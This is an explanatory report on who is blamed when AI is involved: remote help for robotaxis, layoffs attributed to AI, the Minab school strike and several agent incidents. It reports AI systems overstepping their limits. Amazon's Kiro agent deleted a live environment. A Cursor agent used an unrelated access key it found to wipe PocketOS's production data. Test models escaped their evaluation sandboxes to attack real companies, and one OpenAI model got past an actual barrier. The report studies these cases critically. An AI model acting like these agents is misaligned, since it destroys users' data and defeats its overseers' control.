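Companies often have this information already. Nate had its dashboard, Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that it logs every remote action, and Motional, another of the seven companies, also keeps records of its remote assistance. Tesla said that some of the details Markey wanted were trade secrets. Details of how the software works may be, but it is harder to see what a rival could copy from the number of requests for help. If a company has a good reason for secrecy, it could let a regulator or an auditor check the figure. Markey's office has announced a bill that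 includes reporting requirements for remote assistance.

A government that appoints an AI minister could publish a list of the tenders the system has handled, with its recommendation, the final decision and the name of any official who changed the recommendation. An empty list would show that the system had handled no tenders. If the recommendations and decisions always matched, readers would still need to know whether officials had checked the recommendations or just signed them.

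Even an accurate percentage can hide how much a system depends on people. Several robotaxi companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact remote staff in time. Suppose a service runs 400,000 trips a week and its cars need help on 1% of them. The company could fairly advertise that 99% of its trips involve no human help, but without remote staff, cars could be left waiting at the side of the road on 4,000 trips a week.

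## Job cuts attributed to AI

Employers can exaggerate what AI does when they lay people off, as well as when they sell a product. US employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That total includes every planned cut for which they gave AI as the reason, whether or not AI caused it.

### How Challenger counts the cuts

The total comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of the job cuts employers announce. It sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gives, and has listed AI as a reason since 2023. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is therefore not an independent measure of what caused each cut. If the refund shop dismissed ten people because sales had fallen, but announced that its agent had replaced them, the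 AI total would be ten too high. It would be ten too low if the agent had replaced them and the shop called the cuts "restructuring".

The 2025 figures in the table come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and those for May 2026 come from CME Group (2026). The latest totals for all cuts come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The part that employers attributed to AI comes from a Chinese summary of the same report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The row for August to October is the remainder after subtracting the other months.

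| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| May 2026 alone | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI probably jump because a few large employers can announce thousands of cuts at once, sometimes years ahead. The rise between August and November doesn't show that AI became more useful. CME Group advises caution about the count, partly because it doesn't separate cuts due soon from later ones. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that month's AI cuts came from consumer goods makers and insurers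 as well as technology companies. They were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

AI's share of the cuts also rose partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall than in the same months of 2025. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been 12%.

### Three ways AI can lead to a job cut

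An employer that attributes job cuts to AI may mean that AI did the work, that managers expected AI to do the work later, or that the company needed the money to pay for AI.

Suppose the refund shop has 20 support staff, who each settle 500 requests a month. If the agent takes over 6,000 of the 10,000 requests and the shop dismisses 12 people, the agent now does their work. If the agent can settle only 1,000 but the manager dismisses 12 people because a supplier promises 6,000 by next year, the shop has acted on a forecast. Until the forecast comes true, the remaining eight have to settle 1,125 requests each a month. If the shop dismisses 12 people in marketing to pay for the agent, AI is a cause of the cut but does none of the marketing. If a contractor's staff abroad take over the requests, the shop has outsourced the work.

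An expert quoted in the trade publication CFO Brew thinks many current layoffs are meant to pay for AI. A company might cut staff in one product area to fund another where it plans to use AI more, whether or not software could do the work of the people it laid off.

Figures on rehiring suggest that some employers acted on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, though they may have sincerely believed that AI could do the job. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026) reports a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, which asked US hiring managers who had cut a job because of AI whether they had since hired someone for the same or a similar role. Nearly a third had, and in finance 44%. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this result. The survey counted managers rather than jobs, so a manager who cut 50 jobs and refilled one could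 count the same as a manager who refilled all 50.

### What executives and labour data show

Critics most often cite a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) presented it in August as a recent finding, but the original paper, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), is from February. The survey covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before employers announced most of 2026's AI-attributed cuts.

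Executives in the survey estimated AI's effect on their own firm's employment over the past three years, choosing from five answers that ranged from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. Executives answered "no impact" at 95% of firms in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia.

These answers conflict with Challenger's count less than they seem to, because nine firms in ten can report no effect while the tenth dismisses many people. The American answers averaged a 0.09% loss of employment, which would be roughly 144,000 jobs in a country with about 160 million employees. Challenger had counted only about 72,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI by the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, since the survey averages over firms and Challenger counts announcements.

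Studies of workers have found that AI has affected some groups but has had little effect overall. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which estimated that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. That estimate accounts for firm-wide shocks, such as falling sales. They also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment as of 2024. The Danish data predate the time when most companies had agents that could carry out a task by themselves.

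More recent evidence is similar. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab told CFO Brew that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as those industries adopted AI, but so had hiring elsewhere. In Australia, the central bank found no widespread job losses from AI, though job advertisements were weakening in the occupations most exposed to it. Maguire (2026) reports that Australian government research found much the same.

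This is good evidence against mass replacement, but it can't show whether a particular employer is telling the truth. All the US job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 come to less than 0.1% of the country's jobs, so even if AI had caused every one, the national unemployment rate would hardly have moved.

### Qantas and the move to India

On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced a contract with the consulting firm Accenture that would affect around 850 corporate jobs, about 3% of its Australian workforce. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) and Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reported the same plan, but only the first mentioned AI in its headline. Accenture will take over some of the airline's office work, moving most of it to teams in India and keeping some in Australia. It will later transform the work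 further through automation and AI. The first changes are due by mid-2027 and affect finance, procurement, human resources and marketing.

Qantas presented the job cuts as modernisation. Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, wrote to staff that leading organisations were already using AI to transform how they worked and that "standing still is not an option for us", according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). She said Qantas would redesign and simplify the work with Accenture, and that greater efficiency would let the airline keep investing in its customers and staff. The company promised to consult employees and their unions, offer retraining, and move people into other roles where possible, including new ones in Australia.

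Duneja's *The AI layoff question* (2026) reports that the Australian Services Union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The union also said the airline had assured it earlier in the year that it had no plan to move jobs abroad. Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports* reports that Qantas had by then confirmed talks with Accenture but said it had not made a decision.

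Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why the work had to go to other employees first if AI was making the jobs redundant. Qantas could reply that Accenture does such work for many companies and is better placed to automate it. AI would then be a reason for choosing Accenture, but it would not explain why people in India rather than Sydney will be paying the airline's suppliers until the work is automated.

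Qantas also had ordinary reasons to save money. Its annual profit had fallen by about a fifth, its fuel bill was A$610 million over budget, and it had cancelled a A$150 million share buyback. These pressures would have given the airline a reason to outsource the work even without AI, though they don't prove that cost was the main motive.

By Qantas's own account, it is cutting the 850 jobs because Accenture's staff will do the work, and AI is expected to do some of it later, so it would be false to say that AI replaced 850 people. The union's word "launder" also goes too far if it means what Rubel and colleagues mean by agency laundering, because Qantas said openly that most of the work would go to India. Hudson's email overemphasises AI by describing it as a force that left the airline no option. Qantas could have modernised its systems and kept the work in Australia, though probably at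 a higher cost.

### Why employers may often be right

Some of the best evidence that AI replaces paid work comes from freelancers, because clients who stop hiring a freelancer have no layoffs to justify. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%. Agents have since replaced human work in longer tasks too, such as the coding sessions Anthropic studied, in which Claude took many steps a programmer would once have done by hand.

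The pattern of layoffs also gives some support to employers' claims that AI is behind the cuts. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up 16% on the year before, while cuts across all industries fell sharply. If employers were only using AI as an excuse for cuts caused by a weak economy, cuts would probably have risen in other industries too. But technology companies are among the heaviest spenders on AI, so the same pattern would appear if they were cutting staff to pay for it.

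Executives also seem to believe their own forecasts. Across the four countries, 26% of surveyed firms expected AI to reduce their employment over the next three years, and the average forecast was a fall of 0.7%. British executives forecast an average fall of 0.8% in early 2025 and 1.4% by the following winter. They gave these answers in surveys run with central banks, where they had no investors to impress. A firm that expects to need fewer people may cut jobs early to avoid paying staff it thinks it will soon dismiss.

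But the British firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Dismissing thousands at once because of AI is therefore more drastic than most of what those executives expected, and a company that does it should be able to explain why it couldn't wait for people to leave. Challenger's count also leaves out hiring freezes, so it can miss jobs lost to AI while including others that AI had little to do with.

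More of the job cuts attributed to AI are probably due to forecasts of what it will do than to work it has already taken over. The announcements are often about plans for later years, and the executives who reported that AI had had almost no effect so far expected a much larger effect in the future.

### Who gains from each explanation

Gal notes that a company may face criticism for cutting jobs to save money but can appear innovative if it presents the same decision as an AI transformation. The firm that sold the AI also benefits, because the layoffs seem to prove that its product works.

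Whether shareholders gain is less clear. Qantas shares rose 6.34% on the day of the announcement, according to Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), but investors may have been reacting to the cheaper labour. Mark Ma, a business professor whom Tangermann quotes, found that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoff announcements was close to zero. He also argues that such layoffs turn the remaining employees against AI, which makes them less likely to use it productively.

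Justifying job cuts with a forecast about AI is convenient for managers because nobody can disprove the forecast when they announce it. They get the savings immediately and can blame the technology if it disappoints. Saying that the cuts were needed to pay for AI is less flattering, because it implies to staff that managers valued the software more than their jobs. A company might still say so to show investors that it is serious about AI.

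Accusations of AI washing also serve the interests of some who make them. A union has more to bargain over if management chose to move the jobs than if technology made them obsolete. AI companies can deflect public anger by saying, as Sam Altman did, that some employers would have made the cuts anyway.

### What employers would have to report

In a first step towards official figures, New York State has since March 2025 asked employers reporting mass layoffs to state on the form whether automation, including AI, was a reason. Employers may be more careful on an official form than in a press release, but they are still giving their own account of their motives.

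In November 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor both layoffs due to AI and positions left unfilled because of it. Including unfilled positions would capture some of the jobs that disappear without a layoff.

Neither would settle the Qantas dispute, because both rely on the employer to decide what counts as "due to AI". A better report would state how much work each department did before and after the cut, and how much of it employees, contractors and software each do now. Suppose 100 of the 850 Qantas jobs involve processing invoices. If, a year after the handover, Accenture has 95 people in India processing the same number of invoices, the work has moved. If it has 20 people and software handles most of the invoices, most of the work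 has been automated, but only after the Australian staff lost their jobs.

The report should also give the date when the software took over the work, so readers can tell a result from a forecast. An employer that relied on a forecast could publish it with the announcement, then report a year later on whether it came true and how many people had been rehired. To show whether the cuts paid for AI, the employer would have to compare the savings with its AI spending and state which budget the money went to. Human Resources Director suggests a simpler test for staff on the day of the announcement, which is to check whether the plan specifies the work that AI will change. If it doesn't, the plan looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting.

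## Accidents in which people and machines were both blamed

The first explanations of an accident often come out before anyone has examined the records, and each party has something to lose if the others are believed. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the AI's part ranged from recommending a target that officers approved to breaking into outside companies' computers while nobody was watching.

### The school in Minab

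On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and said that two US cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

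Journalists had already reported that the US military was using Claude in its attacks on Iran, so some asked whether Claude had picked the school. The Pentagon would not confirm or deny to Futurism that AI had played a role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, declined to comment while it investigated.

No published evidence shows that Claude chose the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude works with other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

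The main program is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that it combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can use it to find a target, choose a unit and a weapon, and start the attack by clicking on a screen. Palantir's software has included Claude since late 2024, and Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. On that description, identifying "points of interest" is not very different from proposing targets, so the officials' answer leaves some doubt about what Claude contributed.

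Within three weeks of the strike, reporters were blaming people instead of AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) blamed the thousands of analysts who study satellite photographs and build target lists years before a war. The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the base. Albergotti's sources said the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had kept for decades, and that reviewers should have rechecked it in the last day or two before the attack. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

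Later reports weaken both parts of that argument. A US official told the Associated Press that one of those analysts had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people who develop targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note was in a tool not linked to the official target database. Blaming analysts in general would therefore make a crumple zone of the only group known to have identified the building correctly.

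According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the military's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. A program that relies on an old database will repeat its errors, no matter how much the program could find on the internet.

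Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders also received alerts that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, but bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform on which staff developed targets. If that is right, the software correctly flagged the outdated intelligence and people overrode it.

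### Baker's argument about procedure

The writer and researcher Kevin Baker argued in the Guardian that the question about Claude distracted people from the organisation that had carried out the strike. The Texas Orator (2026) quotes his premise that organisations run on formal procedure "need someone inside the process to interpret rules" and to notice when a case no longer fits its category. A compound classed as a military base that now contains a school is such a case. When a military speeds up the procedure, it removes the time in which someone might have noticed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a similar explanation, in which the cause was old data combined with a much faster targeting process, not a language model.

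Later reporting supports Baker on the main point. Someone had noticed the exception but had no way under the procedure to take the school off the target list. Civilian-harm specialists, whose job is to look for such exceptions, did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that the military must not strike.

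The argument about speed is harder to judge. Dataconomy reports that Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. But several teams work at once, so each target could have received more time than that, and the military had probably chosen this target long before. The database entry had also been wrong for years when there was no rush. Speed could still have mattered at the last step, because commanders who wanted hundreds of targets at once had a reason not to recheck old ones.

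Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. A person may well have made that decision, but this doesn't show that they had a fair chance to catch the mistake. A reviewer who saw the old entry, a recommendation from Maven and no sign of a school would have had little reason to object, much like the shop clerk with 72 seconds for each refund.

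### What the Pentagon has not explained

President Donald Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike. In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to it, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Iran blamed the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) faulted the US military for failing to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A former Pentagon official blamed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality and the cuts to staff who worked on civilian harm.

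The officials who told reporters in March that technology was probably not at fault had an interest in protecting Maven, which the Pentagon was planning to fund permanently and extend to every branch of the armed forces. Their explanation was also incomplete. "Human error" was accurate, but it could mean that an analyst missed a new wall or that a commander ignored a warning, and these call for different remedies. The former officials who blame the staff cuts also have interests, since some of them lost influence because of the cuts. But others could check their claim, and Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said much the same about the missing specialists.

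The military's later changes suggest that it saw faults in both the software and the procedure. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building has a civilian use, but it still can't correct the official databases. Central Command also strengthened human review of planned targets.

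Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the school, whether Claude processed any document about it, who approved the strike, or whether anyone carried out the last review. In *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026), Senator Tim Kaine's office asks why the military ignored the analyst's concerns. But if the analyst's note was in a tool that target developers couldn't see, the people who chose the target may never have seen it. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April. The Pentagon had not released it by late October, and Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

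### Amazon's outage and the coding agent Kiro

In the other cases an AI agent took the damaging step itself. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported two months later that Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on (the running programs and settings that make up a service), and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The outage affected a tool that customers in one part of the world use to track their spending.

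Amazon publicly rejected the report's emphasis and called the cause "user error". The company said the engineer involved had wider access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

Both accounts could be right, because the newspaper's sources were describing who decided how to do the task, while Amazon was describing who gave permission. The "user" was also one of Amazon's own engineers, so Amazon was accepting responsibility as a company while saying its product was not at fault. Amazon sells Kiro to other firms, so it had an obvious reason to protect the product. A customer will forgive a badly set permission more easily than an agent that deletes things.

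The weakest part of Amazon's explanation is its claim that any tool could have caused the outage. Any tool with that access could have deleted the environment, but an ordinary script deletes only what its author programmed it to delete. To cause the same outage, a person would have had to decide that deleting a live service was a sensible way to make the change. An engineer might do that, but Amazon gave no evidence of how often engineers do.

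The available evidence does not include the record of the session. If Kiro proposed the deletion in plain words and the engineer clicked "approve", then "user error" is a fair description of most of what went wrong. If the engineer had turned approvals off and asked only for a small repair, Kiro made the choice to delete, and the engineer's mistake was to let it act without approval. Medsker and Virmani's interpretation, in which "user error" turns the engineer into a crumple zone, fits the second possibility much better than the first.

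Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. This sensibly addresses the permission error and would also limit the damage from a bad choice by Kiro, but it would not make Kiro less likely to choose deletion the next time it had access.

### PocketOS and its deleted data

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a test copy of the system. When it ran into a problem with its login details, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took seconds and erased the live data of PocketOS's customers. It also erased the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

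Nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete anything, and the task did not require it. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy and did not check. This was worse than the refund agent's misreading of the returns policy, which at least happened while that agent was doing its assigned job.

The guess could do so much damage because of decisions people had made earlier. PocketOS had created the key for a minor job, managing web addresses, and left it where the agent could read it. Railway's keys were not limited to particular jobs, so this one could also delete data. Railway carried out the deletion with no waiting period or request for confirmation.

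PocketOS's founder blamed Cursor, whose safeguards had not stopped the agent, and Railway, whose design had let one mistake cause a total loss. Railway's chief executive blamed the customer's agent and the powerful key the customer had let it use. Both named real causes, and both had reasons to emphasize them. The founder had to explain to rental firms why their bookings had vanished, and Railway had other customers who would wonder if their backups were safe. The founder also published the agent's written confession. Readers found it more striking than the details of the key, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

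Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that deletions of this kind no longer take effect immediately. As with the refund shop, changing any one of several choices would have prevented the loss. It would not have happened if the key had narrower permissions, if deletion had been delayed, or if the agent had stopped to ask. Separate backups would not have prevented the deletion, but with them PocketOS could have restored its customers' data the same day without Railway's help.

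### Models that left their tests

An OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw in its test environment to reach and break into Hugging Face's servers. After OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic could contact had not noticed.

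Each test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic said in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The instructions also set no limit on where the model could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

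In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had "arguably reasonably" believed it. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular should have checked for internet access before the tests and watched the runs as they happened. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped unprompted.

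Anthropic changed its diagnosis in September, when it also disclosed a fourth incident. It attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment (a tendency to act in ways the developer did not intend and would not accept). One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish the task. Anthropic also regretted relying so heavily in July on the models' stated beliefs.

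The evidence for the new diagnosis came largely from experiments on Mythos 5. Researchers took the responses the model had received from outside systems and showed them to separate copies of it, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly recognised such signs only about 1% of the time during the incident. It could tell real systems from simulated ones, but hardly ever did so once it was pursuing its plan.

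The researchers also restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. When they added signs that the outside systems were real, the model more often wrote that they might be real, but it was no less likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the runs with that statement it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

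In a further experiment, they reminded the model that it could deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. Anthropic had said in July that clearer instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. That may be true of a model that has just started, but once a model is committed to a plan, an instruction evidently becomes much less effective within a few steps, and these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

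The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the incident, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped by chance.

Anthropic stood by what it had said about its own mistakes. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

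### How OpenAI's case differed

OpenAI had tried to seal its test environment, and its model found a way through. Anthropic's models got out through a path that people had left open, though Anthropic and Irregular had each thought there was a barrier. OpenAI's model therefore contributed more to its incident, because it got past an actual barrier, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, drew this contrast itself in the same July article in which it played down its own models' misalignment. The facts about the two routes are not in dispute, but the contrast made Anthropic's models look safer than they were. Mythos 5 did not have to break out of anything, so the incident could not show whether it would have. Anthropic later gave its models tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their test environment, and found that Mythos 5 was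 more willing to leave it than any other model tested.

Outside experts mostly blamed the people who built the tests. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, who runs the firm Above Security, attributes the incidents to "preventable security mistakes" and not to "autonomous rebellion". This leaves out a third possibility, that a model pursues its task too far. Nahum and another expert quoted by Axios lead security companies, and Axios mentions a growing market for products that secure AI test environments. They are right that the mistakes were preventable, but people who sell security products are likely to see the incidents as security problems.

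Anthropic's September diagnosis, that its model was reckless, deserves more weight than its July one, that its test was badly configured. This is partly because the later diagnosis rests on experiments and partly because it was worse for the company, since it raised doubts about a product rather than a test that could be fixed quickly. Anthropic also conceded that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The admission partly served its interests, though, because it cited the incidents as a reason for the coordinated slowing of AI development that it supports. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examine the transcripts and interview its staff, which will be a better check than either of the company's own accounts.

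### Separating the setting from the choice

The table gives the best available answers for each case. It lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests separately because the models got out in different ways.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the means | Who gave permission | Who could have stopped it | Who blamed whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | US commanders | Maven recommended the site and people approved it | Senior commanders, despite warnings about old data | Target reviewers and commanders | Trump first blamed Iran; US officials blamed human error; some critics blamed AI |
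| Amazon | An engineer | Kiro | Amazon, by giving the engineer too much access | The engineer, if Kiro asked first | Amazon blamed user error; the Financial Times' sources pointed to Kiro |
| PocketOS | PocketOS | The agent | Nobody intended to, but the key allowed it | Probably nobody, once the deletion began | The founder blamed Cursor and Railway; Railway blamed the customer's agent and key |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and Irregular | The models | Nobody intended to, but internet access was open | Anthropic or Irregular, by monitoring the runs | Anthropic first blamed mainly the set-up, then also the models |
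| OpenAI's test | OpenAI | The model | Nobody; the model got past a barrier | OpenAI, by monitoring the run | Outside experts blamed the test environment |

In most of these disputes, the parties named a real cause and left out another that would have embarrassed them. An investigator who knows a party's interests knows where to look for the omitted cause, but can't assume that the named cause is false. Amazon, for example, had every reason to talk about permissions, which were in fact too wide.

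An investigator can test whether a setting and a model's choice were both causes by changing one and keeping the other the same. Anthropic came close to doing this when it simulated a faulty test like the one in the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of two newer models. If those rates held outside the simulation, using either newer model in the same faulty test would reduce harmful acts by more than half. Cutting off internet access would prevent nearly all intrusions with any of the models, unless one broke out as OpenAI's did.

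The rates are uncertain because the newer models always said they were in a simulation before they did harm, and this time they were right. But the comparison shows why the configuration error and the model's behavior can both be part of the explanation. The error determined whether the model could reach anyone, and the model's tendencies determined how often it would hurt people it could reach.

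Amazon could test its claim about Kiro in the same way. It could restart Kiro a hundred times from the moment before the deletion, in a harmless copy of the system with the same excessive access, and give a group of engineers the same task. If Kiro deleted the environment in 40 runs and no engineer did, Amazon would be wrong to say that any tool or person might have done the same. If Kiro and the engineers each deleted it no more than once or twice, Amazon's explanation would look much stronger.

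Central Command has what it needs to run a similar test on Minab. It could measure how much depended on the old record by correcting the entry for the school and seeing whether Maven, as it worked in February, still recommends the site. It could also measure how far the recommendation itself made people stop checking. For this, it could show reviewers a mixture of real military sites and converted ones, with Maven's recommendation beside only some of them, and count how many schools they approve with and without the recommendation.

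## Whether describing an AI as autonomous moves blame

Amazon called its outage "user error", and PocketOS's founder blamed a coding agent. Each had reason to hope that the description would affect whom people blamed. Researchers have tested whether such descriptions do, mostly by giving people invented stories that vary the AI's role. People blame a user much less if the AI chose the harmful step itself. Giving an AI a human name or a job title has weaker effects, and people who blame the AI usually still blame the company behind it.

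### Who decided to hack the bank

In an online study, about 160 British and American adults each read one of the three versions of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story. They then rated how much they blamed the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so a reader could blame both fully.

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency: the user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
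| Medium agency: the user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| High agency: the AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

The user orders a crime in the low-autonomy version but makes an innocent request in the medium one. Readers would probably have blamed the user less for that reason alone, so the change in blame between the two versions is not strong evidence that autonomy moves blame from people to machines.

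The medium and high versions are a better test because the user orders no crime in either. Giving the AI more autonomy made no difference between them. Readers apparently cared about who decided to hack the banks, not whether the AI had also thought of making money. They still gave the user a score of 49 in the high version, perhaps for using such a system at all.

Carro and Lagnado had already tried the medium version on 50 other people and asked them to explain their scores. About 26% of the explanations mentioned what each party intended or could foresee, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned that someone had broken a rule.

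### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. About 160 other people read these versions. The table compares the blame a human and an AI received in the same role.

| Part in the crime | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Obeys an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
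| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack when asked only for money | 94 | 74 |

Readers blamed a human more than an AI in every row, by 20 to 40 points. The gap was widest for obeying an order to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers thought a person could have refused, while an AI had little choice. If so, people blame an AI less because they think it lacks autonomy, and a firm that calls its AI autonomous may lead them to blame the AI more.

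Zhou (2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to other humans in matched situations. On average, people attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents than to the humans.

### When the story mentions the developer

In a further experiment, again with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to the story, which had previously included only a user and the AI. In the low-agency version, the developer's own tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer skipped the tests, and the user left the AI unsupervised after asking it for money.

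Readers gave the developer a blame score of 78 in the low-agency version and 82 in the medium-agency one, compared with 49 and 68 for the AI. Readers blamed the user less when the story mentioned a developer, especially in the medium-agency version, but they blamed the AI about as much either way. They also made little distinction between a developer that ignored a warning and one that never looked for it.

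This is good evidence that people can blame an AI heavily without excusing its developer. But participants could blame the developer only because the story told them what it had done wrong, and a press release about a "rogue AI" is unlikely to mention skipped tests. The developer was also careless in both versions of the story, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system well.

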